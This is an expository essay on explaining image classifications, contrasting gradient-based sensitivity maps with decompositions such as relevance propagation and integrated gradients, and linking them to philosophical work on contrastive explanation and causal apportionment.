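# Contrastive and decompositional questions in explaining image classifications

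## Two questions about one classification score

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a category, such as "car", "rooster" or "volcano". Most today are neural networks, which compute the category through many layers of simple arithmetic, using settings learned from labelled examples. Anyone with access to the network can inspect this arithmetic, but there is too much of it for a person to see why a particular photograph was classified as a rooster. Researchers have therefore developed methods that trace a single classification back to the image and mark the pixels that contributed to it.

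Asking how much a pixel contributed to a classification score can mean two things. The contrastive question is which changes to the image would raise or lower the network's output, and by how much. It involves comparing the image with slightly different images. The decompositional question is how the network's actual output divides among the pixels. For example, some of the output might come from a rooster's comb and some from its feathers, while the background might subtract from it. The two questions often have different answers, and a pixel that ranks first under one can rank last under the other.

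### Pixels, scores and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …). A grey image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The network uses this list to compute a class score, f(x), for each possible category. Many authors call this score a logit. A last step converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one.

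Explanation methods often use the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to maximise a network's score for a given class. The probability of "car" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall, so a search that maximises the probability can succeed without making the image any more like a car.

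The gradient describes how the score f(x) responds to small changes in the pixel values. Each entry is a partial derivative, the rate at which f(x) changes when one pixel value increases slightly and all others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. A pixel's sensitivity is the size of its entry, and some authors discard the sign by taking the absolute value, others by taking the square.

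A heatmap is an image that shows one number per pixel as a colour. Simonyan and colleagues made theirs from the gradient, using the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels. They called the result a saliency map. It marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. They expected these pixels to coincide with the object's location.

### A classifier with three pixels

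The two questions already part company in the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take three pixels and the score

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

and let each pixel value measure how strongly some local feature is present, with 0 for a feature that is absent. For the image x = (0, 4, 1) the score is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, here 3, 1 and −2. Increasing pixel 1 by one unit raises the score from 2 to 5, increasing pixel 2 by one unit raises it from 2 to 3, and increasing pixel 3 by one unit lowers it from 2 to 0. To divide up the score of 2 instead, one can assign each pixel its own term in the sum. These shares add up to the score, a requirement known as completeness.

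| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the image | 0 | 4 | 1 | |
| Weight | 3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Squared sensitivity | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Share of the score | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The score is most sensitive to pixel 1, but pixel 1 contributes nothing to it because the feature it represents is absent from this image. The score is least sensitive to pixel 2, which contributes more than the entire score. Both rows are correct because they are answers to different questions. Editing pixel 1 would raise the score with the smallest possible change, even though none of the current score of 2 came from that pixel.

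A second image makes the difference plainer. For x = (2, 0, 1) the score is 4 and the shares are 6, 0 and −2, while the squared sensitivities are still 9, 1 and 4. In a linear classifier the sensitivities describe the classifier alone and are the same for every image. (In a deep network the gradient does vary from image to image, so there the separation is less clean.)

Completeness alone does not determine the shares, so a decomposition needs further rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give a counterexample that also applies to the three pixels. It divides the score in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring the sign. The shares become 0, 4/3 and 2/3, which still add up to 2, but pixel 3 now counts for the class instead of against it. Bach and colleagues find this unrealistic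 for many classification problems and prefer shares that keep the sign of each term.

Both sides have used linear classifiers to support their view. Simonyan and colleagues used one to motivate their saliency maps, writing that the magnitude of the weights in a linear model defines how important the pixels are for the class. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, argued that a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is also present, so the right quantity is the weight times the pixel value. The two views disagree less than it seems, because the weights measure what is important to the class in general, while the products measure what a given image supplied. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) uses both for a linear classifier of handwritten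 digits. The gradient recovers how each class weights every pixel, and the gradient times the input divides the whole score among the pixels. In an image of a 6, for example, most pixels count against the class "1".

### The car, the scooter and the rooster

For neural networks, the distinction emerged in 2015, when Bach and colleagues asked how much each pixel contributes to a positive or negative result. They proposed layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score backwards through the network and divides it up at every layer. They gave two reasons for not using derivatives at the image itself. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. Second, they wanted to explain the score relative to a state of maximal uncertainty, where f(x) = 0, and the gradient does not necessarily lead towards the nearest such state.

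Later that year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that partial derivatives do not, strictly speaking, explain "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image". Sensitivity analysis, which uses these derivatives, "targets a slightly different problem", they wrote, namely what change would make the image belong more or less to the category "car". For each pixel, the gradient gives a direction in colour space in which the score rises, but it does not show whether the region holds evidence for or against the car.

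Samek and colleagues (2016) add the example of a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity heatmap has large values on the empty street, where nothing resembles a scooter. They explain that motorbike-like structures placed there would certainly increase the score. Their own method marks only the scooter-like structures that are in the picture. More generally, they write that sensitivity analysis explains a local variation of the function, while decomposition explains why the function reached its value rather than zero.

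Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe an image of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to restore the covered parts of the bird would most probably raise the score for "rooster", so a sensitivity heatmap would mark the flowers, even though yellow flowers don't indicate a rooster. The decomposition instead attributes the classification to the red comb and wattle.

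These examples illustrate the contrastive question well, but a gradient measures somewhat less than they suggest. Painting a motorbike onto a street, or feathers over flowers, changes many pixels by large amounts at once, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel with the rest held fixed. A large edit to a region can therefore raise the score a lot even if the gradient there is small. The street may also look bright because of noise. Binder (2022), in the keynote talk *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, attributes much of the noise in gradient-based heatmaps to "gradient shattering", an effect in deep networks that makes gradients erratic.

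Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) returned to the car example in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They wrote that sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not "the more basic question" of what makes this image a car. They also pointed out that squared sensitivities add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is the 14 in the table for the three-pixel example. Sensitivities are thus also a decomposition, but of the local variation of the score rather than the score itself.

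The word "basic" calls for some caution, because Montavon, Samek and Müller all helped develop relevance propagation, which answers the question they rank first. Several of these papers also report deletion experiments in which their method performs better than the alternatives. A user who wants to know what would have to change for the network to give a different answer would be unlikely to agree that shares are more basic. Binder, another of the 2015 authors, took a more relaxed view in his 2022 talk. He wrote in his slides that the definition of an explanation depends on the question, listed sensitivity and decomposition next to each other, and added that "no method rules them all".

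The distinction does not depend on this group's preferences, either. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates it with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second investment adds far more capital per unit invested, but if, say, 1,000 goes into the first and 10 into the second, the first yields 1,050 of the final capital and the second 100. The paper calls the rates a local attribution and the amounts a global one. In a linear model like this, multiplying the rates by the inputs gives the amounts exactly, but the rates and amounts still differ, so the paper cannot be literally right that these two different tasks converge only when the model is linear. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the terms "local" and "global" and recommends comparing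 the two kinds of explanation separately, because they capture subtly different aspects.

### Two senses of "contrastive"

So far, "contrastive" has meant comparing an image with the same image after something in it is changed, and current work also uses the word this way. *DECAF* (You, 2026) uses "contrastive" for comparing a prediction with what would happen if a feature, region, concept or context were different. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change is enough to change the predicted class, so a change in the score alone would not qualify.

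Other authors use "contrastive" to mean a comparison between classes, with the image unchanged. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the example of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, and contrasts the class the network predicts with another class such as "flamingo". "Class contrast" is a better name for this, since either of the two questions can involve a comparison between classes.

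The three pixels show how. Suppose the classifier has a second class with the score g(x) = x₂ − 3x₃, which for the image (0, 4, 1) comes to 1. The network prefers f, by 2 to 1. Why f rather than g? The difference between the scores is

f(x) − g(x) = 3x₁ + x₃

and its value of 1 comes entirely from pixel 3. Pixel 2, with the largest share in f, supplies just as much to g and drops out. Pixel 3 counts against f, but it counts more heavily against g, and so it is what tips the balance. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) makes the same point about relevance propagation in deep networks: pixels with high relevance for a class need not be the ones that distinguish it from other classes. And for the difference f − g one can again ask either question. Pixel 1 has the highest sensitivity here as well, and again no share.

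### What a heatmap leaves open

Sensitivities and shares both give one number per pixel, and both are displayed as a coloured picture over the same photograph, so a reader cannot tell from the picture which question was asked. In 2015, Samek and colleagues defined a heatmap as the result of applying some function to the image, the classifier and the pixel, which covers both cases. The terminology does not distinguish them either, since their 2017 paper uses "importance" both for what sensitivity analysis quantifies and for what heatmaps in general display.

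Two colours, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against, suggest that a map shows shares, because the usual sensitivity maps discard the sign. But a map can also show signed gradients or unsigned shares. The numbers would be a better guide, since complete shares add up to the class score, which in the example is 2, not 14. A reader who has only the picture cannot add them up, and rescaling the numbers to fit a colour range changes the total anyway.

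A single saliency map also cannot serve both purposes in general. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a weak requirement of local attribution. The paper derives the latter requirement from the practice of interpreting a linear model by its weights.

A reader who mistakes one kind of map for the other can misjudge what the network relied on. Suppose a map highlights the flowers in front of a rooster. If the colours show shares of the score, the flowers raised the rooster score, and the developers should look for a fault in the training data, such as too many roosters photographed in gardens. If the colours show sensitivities, the highlighting means only that small changes to the flowers would change the score, and the network may have classified the bird by its comb.

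## Contrast and apportionment in the philosophy of explanation

Philosophers studied both questions long before anyone asked them about image classifiers. In one tradition, an explanation is an account of why one thing happened rather than another. Another tradition concerns whether, when an outcome has several causes, anyone can say how much of it each cause contributed. The contrastive question about a class score belongs to the first tradition and the decompositional question to the second, although most divisions of a score also involve a comparison.

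### Facts and foils

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" is several questions. The person asking may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he didn't throw the apple away, but as Gijsbers (2011) points out in *Explanation and determination*, it does not explain why he chose it over the other fruit. Van Fraassen called the set of alternatives the contrast class. According to Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, van Fraassen held that anyone asking such a question takes the fact to be true and every other member of the contrast class to be false. The answer must be true and relevant to the fact.

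Alan Garfinkel made a similar case at about the same time, using the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but not why he robbed anything at all. Garfinkel held that we always explain a state of affairs relative to a definite range of alternatives, never on its own.

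The alternatives also narrow down the causes. Germund Hesslow, whose theory Miller summarises, considers a barn that burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, but other barns contained both and did not burn. For a cause to explain the fire, Hesslow therefore requires that this barn would not have burned without it and that the other barns would have burned with it. The cigarette meets both conditions, but oxygen meets only the first.

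David Lewis and Peter Lipton turned the idea into rules for choosing which cause to cite. Lewis's rule was to cite an event in the history of the fact that would not have belonged to the history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and had he gone to Oxford, the Monash invitation would presumably have played no part. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton called the alternative the foil, and his Difference Condition deals with this problem by requiring a cause of the fact together with the absence of a corresponding event in the actual history of the foil's failure to occur. The Monash invitation meets this condition only if no invitation came from Oxford.

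Miller applies the Difference Condition to a program that correctly classifies a photograph as a crow. A full list of the features it used would include the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. A user who wonders why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows the animal is a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too. A good answer would mention only what differs, such as the white in a magpie's plumage. This answer is shorter than the full list, and the person giving it can see from the user's choice of foil what the user had not understood.

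Evidence that people want such answers comes from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its four main findings are that people explain events relative to a foil, even if nobody states it; pick out one or two causes instead of listing them all; find causes more satisfying than probabilities; and adapt an explanation to what they think the listener believes. These findings describe what people ask for and accept, mostly when they explain everyday events to each other. They do not show that a question without a foil has no answer, and a developer searching a network for faults may well prefer the full list of causes.

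A foil specifies which other outcome is at issue, but not what would have brought it about. James Woodward addressed this second question in *Making Things Happen* (2003), arguing that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. He meant differences made by interventions, which are changes to a supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. A falling barometer needle is a reliable sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so the needle does not explain the storm.

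Miller's survey distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual, which is a situation in which the cause is missing. For the crow, the foil is the label "magpie", and a counterfactual might be the same photograph with white patches on the wings. Class contrast starts from the other label, while the contrastive question about a class score starts from the altered photograph, where the different outcome may be just a slightly lower score.

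Gijsbers further distinguishes contrasts that need two explanations from those that need one. A standard example of the first kind is "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" Both men could have developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. Explaining the contrast therefore means applying the same generalisation twice, once to Smith, who had untreated syphilis, and once to Jones, who did not. Adam's case needs only one explanation, because he could not both eat the apple and throw it away. A photograph and its edited copy are like Smith and Jones, because the same function produces both scores. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the edit accounts for the whole difference in score.

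### Questions without a foil

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose work Miller's survey covers, distinguished contrastive questions from plain-fact questions. People typically ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain-fact questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. Answering a plain-fact question means tracing an unbroken causal chain up to the fact.

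Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, finds that plain-fact questions also arise in machine learning. A person can ask why a model made a particular prediction about them without having any other prediction in mind. If the model is simple enough, such as a linear one with few variables, describing the whole function fully answers the question. Räz also argues that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining. Someone who asks which small change to their data would have reversed a decision takes the model for granted, so no answer can reveal that the decision-maker should have used a different model.

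The usual reply is that "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not P?" Gijsbers favours this reading because it lets a single theory cover all explanations. But "not P" includes every way P could have failed to occur, so it doesn't narrow the question, and Lipton argued that answering it amounts to giving all the causes of P. On this reading, every explanation is contrastive in form, but people can still ask for a complete account, as the objector claimed.

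Dennis Temple attacked the theory from the opposite direction, arguing that contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones, since to explain why P rather than Q is just to explain why P and not Q. Lipton replies with a counterexample. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went to the theatre at all. Gijsbers strengthens the example with a theatregoer who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones even more. That preference still explains the choice between the two plays, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason he saw *Jumpers*. In Gijsbers's analysis, anyone answering the contrastive question can take it as given that he went to one of the two plays. The plain question is harder to answer because it does not allow that assumption.

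A neural network's arithmetic is a complete account of how it produces an output, whereas no such account exists for a night out or a barn fire. Räz notes that a complete description of the function would also determine what would happen with any other input. Nobody could grasp such a description of a deep network, so people rely on particular comparisons instead.

However, even a complete account of how the score came about leaves open how much of the score belongs to each pixel. If some why-questions have no foil, the decompositional question can be asked without one, but it still has to be answered. Many decompositions do have something like a foil. For example, Samek and colleagues described theirs as explaining why the function reached its value rather than zero.

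### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an article on human genetics first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of an individual outcome each one produced. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, one can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Likewise, it makes no sense to ascribe so many inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

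The two walls differ in whether the contributions are additive. A function is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one input:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Changing one input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. A man who lays 300 bricks adds 300 bricks to the wall whether his colleague has laid 200 or 500. Conversely, if the effect of each input never depends on the others, one can write the result as a sum of this kind by putting the inputs in place one at a time, in any order, and adding up their effects. Mortar and bricks do not combine this way, because the amount of wall that an extra bucket of mortar makes possible depends on how many bricks there are to join.

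Forces pass this test, because gravity and an electric field each give a charged particle the same acceleration whether or not the other is present. But some effects of forces can't be divided between them. Suppose two equal pushes in the same direction each add 1 metre per second to the speed of a 2-kilogram object that starts at rest. Each push contributes half of the final speed of 2 metres per second. The object's kinetic energy, however, is 1 joule after one push and 4 joules after both, so whichever push comes second adds 3 joules.

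Something similar happens in the last step of a classifier. Suppose two features each add 2 to a class score that starts at 0, while the score of the only other class stays at 0. The two features contribute equally to the total score of 4. But the probability of the class rises from 50% to 88% with one feature and to 98% with both, so whichever feature comes first accounts for 38 percentage points and the other for 10.

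When a function isn't additive, the separate effects of the inputs may not add up to the total. The table shows three ways of combining two pixels, each with value 1, and how much the score drops when one of them changes to 0.

| Score | Value for (1, 1) | Loss without pixel 1 | Loss without pixel 2 | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

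The product is like the wall with mortar because it needs both pixels, so one could credit the entire score to either. In the last row one pixel is enough, so removing either one alone makes no difference. The two pixels enter the formula in the same way, so one could give each half the score in both cases. This equal split rests on a principle of fairness, just as a foreman can pay the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks the same wage without measuring how much of the wall each built. The Shapley value, a rule of fair division from game theory, extends the equal split to any number of inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which one could add them.

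In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed from whether it made a difference. Suppose that, in the first pair of bricklayers, the second man would have laid all the bricks if the first had stayed at home. The first man then contributed 300 bricks but made no difference to the height of the wall. Whoever unlocked the builder's yard that morning laid no bricks but may have made the difference between a wall and no wall. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have conflated two concepts of cause, only one of which depends on what people find relevant or salient. As evidence, he cites the puzzles about outcomes that had more causes than they needed, like the one in the last row of the table.

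Philosophers still disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that it does, and points to everyday questions such as which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. Some of these questions have clear answers because the contributions are additive. The total waste in the river is the sum of the tonnes from each factory, but the number of dead fish may not be a sum of separate contributions, for instance if the two kinds of waste are poisonous only in combination.

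Most of Lewontin's article explains why geneticists' way around this problem fails. They divided up a person's deviation from the population's average height instead of the height itself. One part reflects how far people with the same genes differ from the average, and another reflects how far people in the same environment do. A third part covers the interaction between genes and environment, and a remainder covers chance. The definitions of the interaction and the remainder guarantee that the parts always add up to the whole deviation.

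The result, however, depends on the population. If the score is x₁ × x₂, differences in pixel 1 change the score a lot across images in which pixel 2 is usually bright, and very little across images in which pixel 2 is usually dark, though the function is the same. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the function itself, which they call the norm of reaction. It is a table of the trait that results from each combination of genes and environment. He plotted one from earlier data on the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so a chromosome that did better than another at one temperature could do worse at the next.

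### Apportioning relative to a comparison

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) shares Lewontin's doubts about ANOVA but disputes the claim that no one can apportion responsibility for a single outcome. He defines the strength of a cause as the actual outcome minus the outcome that would have occurred with the cause at some other level and everything else the same. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to a height of 85. With average fertiliser it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertiliser has a strength of 30 relative to the average kind. A normal breed with the expensive fertiliser would have reached 80, so the modified breed has a strength of 5 relative to the normal breed. Northcott concludes that one can apportion responsibility for a single plant's height, but that no apportionment is uniquely correct, because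 the strengths depend on the comparison chosen.

Whether Northcott's numbers add up depends, again, on additivity. The worst combination in his table is an old breed with cheap fertiliser, which grows to 15. Relative to these baselines, the fertiliser has a strength of 60 and the breed a strength of 10, which together account for the full difference of 70. They add up because Northcott left interactions out of the table to keep it simple. He also discusses a comparison with a plant that has no genes or no environment, which he suspects is behind the orthodox view. The plant's height would be zero either way, so genes and environment each have a strength of 85, for a total of 170. Northcott's measure gives a meaningful number for each cause, but that number is the effect of a change, so it answers a contrastive question and does not guarantee completeness.

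He is right that the comparison matters, even when a function is additive. Additivity determines how the difference between two scores is divided among the pixels, but not which two scores to compare. The earlier three-pixel classifier, with the score 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, gave the image (0, 4, 1) the shares 0, 4 and −2 when each pixel was compared with 0. Comparing the image with (1, 1, 1) instead changes the shares to −3, 3 and 0, which add up to 0 because both images have a score of 2.

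### Trying out changes

Biologists can rarely observe a norm of reaction. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure one for complex human traits, since nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. But anyone who can run a neural network can give it the same photograph with a different comb on the rooster, record the new score, and repeat this as often as they like. Such an edit is also a clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because changing one input value leaves all the others unchanged. A single run will confirm or refute a claim that raising pixel 1 by one unit would raise the score by 3.

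Some claims about changes are harder to check. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so nobody can run a network on every variant of it. One run can show that a particular edit changes the score, but showing that no small edit does so would require a mathematical proof. The runs also provide evidence only about the network. A real rooster without a comb would differ from the edited photograph in other ways.

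Claims about shares face a different difficulty. Two people can agree on the score that x₁ × x₂ gives to every possible image and still disagree about whether pixel 1 supplied half the score of the image (1, 1). Further runs cannot settle the disagreement because they already agree on every result.

A defender of decomposition might answer that edits also involve conventions. Removing the comb means putting something in its place, and a grey patch may give a different score from a blue one. The result is a fact once somebody specifies the patch, but so is a share once somebody specifies the rule of division, since anyone who applies the rule will get the same number. This answer makes edits and shares more alike, but one difference remains. People who use different patches have tried different things and do not contradict each other, whereas people who use different rules often claim to measure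 the same thing, how much pixel 1 contributed. They can avoid the contradiction by making the rule part of the question, as Northcott does with his comparisons, but they must then justify asking that question rather than another.

### Do the weighted sums supply the rule?

One possible reason is that every step of a network's calculation can be inspected, whereas Lewontin's geneticists could not observe every step by which genes and environment produce a person's height. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results, and a sum divides into its terms as a wall divides into bricks. One can therefore divide the score layer by layer down to the pixels, as relevance propagation does. On this view, the weighted sums provide the rule for dividing the score, so no convention is needed.

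Each weighted sum does divide in this way, but most networks apply a further step to the result, and that step is not additive. A common one replaces negative numbers with 0. Two small networks with this step can both compute the score in the last row of the table, the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, for any pixel values that are not negative:

Network A: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), score = h₁ − h₂

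Network B: h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), score = 1 − h

For the image (1, 1), network A has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the score is h₁ − h₂ = 1. Working backwards, each pixel gets a share of 1 from h₁. The subtracted h₂ is the sum 1 + 1 − 1, where the last term is a constant that belongs to neither pixel. If we treat the constant as a contributor like any other, each pixel loses 1 and the constant gains 1, which leaves the pixels with 0 and the constant with the whole score. If we divide the subtracted 1 between the pixels only, in proportion to their terms, each loses ½ and keeps ½. Both divisions are compatible with the weighted sums.

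In network B, h is 0 for this image, so both methods assign the whole score to the constant in the last step and nothing to the pixels. The first method therefore gives the same answer for both networks. This answer is odd because it gives the pixels no credit, even though the score would be 0 if both pixels were dark. The second method gives each pixel ½ in network A and 0 in network B, although the two networks produce the same score for every image.

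Networks of this type are exactly linear near most images, where small changes do not switch any unit on or off, but this does not help to divide a score that arises over a larger change. Lewontin had already made a similar point in genetics against people who defended additive models as a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. Such an approximation holds only near the point where it is made, and they wanted conclusions about the whole range. Near the image (1, 1), for example, small changes to the pixels have no effect on the score, but knowing this does not help to divide the score of 1 that arose as both pixels went from dark to bright.

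A defender can accept that shares differ between networks A and B. Two building crews can put up identical walls with a different division of labour, and an explanation of how a particular network arrived at its score should depend on the steps it took. This position is reasonable, but it treats shares as descriptions of a calculation, so one cannot transfer them to another network merely because it gives the same scores. The choice over the constant also remains, because it arose within network A. Somebody has to make that choice and justify it, as Bach and colleagues did for keeping the sign of each term.

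## What gradients say about small changes to pixels

Gradients answer the contrastive question with the least computation. Running a network on an edited photograph tests one edit, while a single backward pass gives the effect of a small change to each pixel value. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed gradients as explanations for classifiers in general, not only neural networks. It used the gradient of the predicted probability and described it as showing how one would have to move a data point to change its label. This overstates what the gradient shows about large moves, but the paper was clearly addressing the contrastive question.

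### From backward pass to heatmap

To make a gradient heatmap, one first runs the network forwards on the image. This gives the class score and shows which units are on, meaning that their weighted sum is positive and the network does not replace it with 0. The backward pass starts with 1 at the class score and works towards the image. It multiplies by the weight at each connection, puts 0 at each unit that is off, and adds the results where connections meet. The result at each pixel value is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that value.

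A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Another option is the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the three squares, though some authors leave out the root. The choice can affect which pixel ranks first. If one pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 and another has 0.6, 0 and 0, the second has the larger maximum (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the larger norm (0.65 against 0.6). The maximum measures the effect of changing only the most sensitive channel, while the norm measures the effect of changing all three in the most effective proportions.

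The last step turns the numbers into colours. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) report in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels usually have much higher gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

Some evidence suggests that the sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained without any boxes. All five of their guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had used boxes in training. The boxes also depended on a second algorithm, which extended the most sensitive 5% of pixels to neighbouring areas of similar colour, because the gradient might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

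### What disappears with the sign

A positive derivative means brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative one means darkening it would. A heatmap without the sign shows which pixels to edit but not whether to brighten or darken them.

Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless found that photographs gave clearer maps without the gradient's sign. They suggest that the sign depends on context. Gradients would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. A negative derivative also does not make a pixel evidence against the class. The dark ball's pixels may be why the network recognised it, and darkening them further would raise the score.

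In other fields, researchers often compute gradients to learn their sign. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, and examined the gradients for chemical groups that tend to make molecules harmful or harmless. A chemist modifying a drug needs to know which effect each group has. For epoxides, a group that usually makes molecules more harmful, the gradients were almost all positive, except in steroids, where they were almost all just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids.

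### What the squares add up to

Squaring removes the sign too, and as already mentioned, the squares add up to the squared length of the gradient:

(∂f/∂x₁)² + (∂f/∂x₂)² + … = ‖∇f(x)‖²

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show what the squares divide by taking a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. Suppose all three pixels of the earlier classifier 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ have the value 1, so the score is 2, and let the step be 0.01 times the gradient. The pixels change to 0.97, 0.99 and 1.02, and the score falls to 1.86. One can therefore write the original score as

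2 = 1.86 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04

where the last three numbers are the squared sensitivities times 0.01. They divide up the 0.14 that was lost in the step, and the other 1.86 belongs to no pixel. With a smaller step, even less of the score would be divided. Only the relative sizes of the squares therefore mean anything.

The same paper tested sensitivity heatmaps on a network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The maps had considerable values at the empty border of the image. A decomposition should not give an empty border credit for a digit, so these values are a fault if the map is read that way. They may not be a fault in an answer to the contrastive question, since drawing something on the border might well have changed the score.

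### The objections of Bach and colleagues

Bach and colleagues' first objection to gradients is that the slope at an image has no direct relationship to the score there. This is easy to confirm, because adding 100 to a classifier's score for every image leaves the gradient unchanged.

Their second objection was that the gradient need not point towards a nearby point on the boundary, where f(x) = 0 and the decision changes. Following it may lead to a distant part of the boundary, or to a local optimum where the decision is still the same. A score with two pixels illustrates the problem:

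f(x) = the smaller of 1 + x₁ and 4x₂

For the image (2, 1), the two terms are 3 and 4, so the score is 3. Only pixel 1 affects the score when changed slightly, so the gradient is (1, 0). But darkening pixel 1 all the way to 0 only lowers the score to 1, whereas darkening pixel 2 to 0, which is half as large a change, takes the image to the boundary.

### Flat stretches and peaks

The best-known counterexample needs only one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the network

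f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A network with one hidden unit can have a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the hidden unit is off, so the gradient is 0 even though the score is 1. Researchers call this saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because the product is also 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues propose that if an image and a reference differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive some credit. The gradient breaks this rule because x = 0 and x = 2 have different scores, but the gradient at x = 2 gives x no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from the reference to the image and gives x the full score of 1. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* instead assigns the 1 to the constant in the formula and nothing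 to x.

This can also happen when a score is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which at x = 1 has a score of about 0.993 and a slope of only 0.034.

The gradient is also zero at a peak. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) study detectors whose score measures how far an input is from the normal examples. Suppose the normal values of some measurement lie around 0 and around 10. Between them, the score is highest at 5, where its slope is zero, so sensitivity analysis gives no importance to the measurement that made the input an anomaly. Beyond the normal values, the slope is not zero, but it doesn't grow with distance, so it doesn't show how anomalous an input is.

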